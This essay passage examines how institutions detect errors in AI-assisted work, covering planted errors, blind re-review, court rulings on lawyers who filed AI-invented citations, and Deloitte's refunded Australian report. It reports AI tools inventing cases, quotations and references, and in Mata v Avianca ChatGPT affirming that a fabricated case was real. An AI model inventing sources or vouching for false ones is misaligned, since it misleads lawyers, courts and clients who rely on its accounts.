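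Airport software already adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, and tells the security officer afterwards that the weapon wasn't real. A hospital that planted errors in an AI system's output would have to be more careful, because a doctor who missed one might treat a patient based on it. The hospital could use old cases in a training session, or have the system reveal the error before any order goes through. A law firm could plant a false citation in an internal draft and remove it before filing. Planting errors comes close to the three-step test of Jacovi and colleagues, since it briefly makes a system less reliable and shows whether people respond.

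The main weakness of planting errors is that they may be easier to spot than real ones. Doctors who catch a planted drug dose ten times too high might still miss a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Staff who know that errors are being planted may also check more carefully than usual, although a hospital might welcome that.

The other method is blind re-review, in which a second professional reviews a sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's output or the first professional's decision. The hospital then compares the results. The sample must include recommendations that doctors accepted, because reviewing only overrides would miss bad advice that doctors followed. Among 100 accepted recommendations, the reviewer would find about five wrong in the "better advice" column and 22 in the "less checking" column.

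Re-review finds errors that really occur, but a professional has to spend time on each case. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a hospital needs a third opinion when the first two differ. In work such as property valuation, where competent people can reach different figures, a firm would have to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error.

### Lawyers who relied on invented cases

Courts, by contrast, see the mistakes that someone caught. A false citation is unusually easy to prove because a reader can check whether the cited case exists.

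The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025, in which the High Court considered the conduct of lawyers in two cases. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five judgments that didn't exist. She denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either included false citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be enough to begin contempt proceedings. It chose not to begin them, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about her training and supervision. It referred her and the solicitor on the case to their regulators.

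In the second, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for the accuracy of legal research. It didn't find the solicitor in contempt, because he hadn't known the citations were false, but it referred him to his regulator too.

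The lawyers in both cases had a duty to check, and sincere trust in a source didn't release them from it. The judges didn't ask whether the AI tool was generally good enough to deserve trust. The penalty depended partly on what a lawyer knew, how experienced she was and how honestly she explained herself.

American courts have reasoned in much the same way. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), the first of these cases to become widely known, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT for cases, then asked it whether one of them was real, and it said yes. Asking the same source again adds almost nothing as a check, but the judge based the finding of bad faith more on the lawyers' decision to stand by the cases after their opponents and the court had questioned them. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000.

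Penalties have since become heavier. In *Johnson v Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, after concluding that fines weren't deterring others. Only one of the three had used ChatGPT. The other two had put their names to the filings without checking the citations, relying on their colleague instead, and the court treated that as no better than relying on the software.

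### A refund in Australia

A large consulting firm and its client have also missed invented sources. In 2025 Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department accepted and published the report, which cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of by a colleague whose work he knew. Other references were also false, as was a quotation attributed to a court judgment.

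Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but readers of the first version couldn't tell which statements were based on real evidence.

The first version was a success by the measures of use and client acceptance until Rudge read it. Its references looked normal, so an ordinary reader would have had no reason to search for them. It took someone who knew the field to notice the problem, and there may be similar reports that no such person has read.

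### What a count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI. It held more than 500 decisions before the end of 2025 and has grown since. Many concern people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of failures by lawyers.

The growth doesn't show that reliance on AI is becoming more careless either. Roughly,

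recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share that contain a false citation × chance that a court finds it and writes about it.

Suppose the number of recorded cases doubles in a year. If three times as many filings were prepared with AI, and courts became twice as likely to catch a false citation, the share of those filings with a false citation must have fallen to a third of what it was (3 × 2 × ⅓ = 2). If use and detection didn't change, the share must have doubled. Nobody has counted the filings, so readers of the database can't tell which happened.

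AI errors can easily go undetected. In *Noland v Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in one brief were false. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's costs, partly because the other side hadn't noticed the false quotations either. Other kinds of mistakes are even harder to detect. For example, if an AI tool misses the precedent that would have won a case, the brief contains nothing false to find.

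Individual success stories don't show how often a tool helps. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard a suspicious sound in a baby's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a defect. She says she would have missed it without AI Consult. Her account is good evidence that the tool can help, but in the trial of more than 9,000 patients, any such benefits were too few to show up clearly in the rate of treatment failure.

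Courts could estimate how often filings cite invented cases by checking the citations in a random sample. If five filings in a sample of 1,000 cited an invented case, the true rate would probably lie between 0.2 and 1.2 percent. Repeating the check each year would show whether the rate was falling. Software could do most of the checking, since looking up whether a case exists is simple, but a lawyer would still need to check whether the real cases support the arguments built on them.
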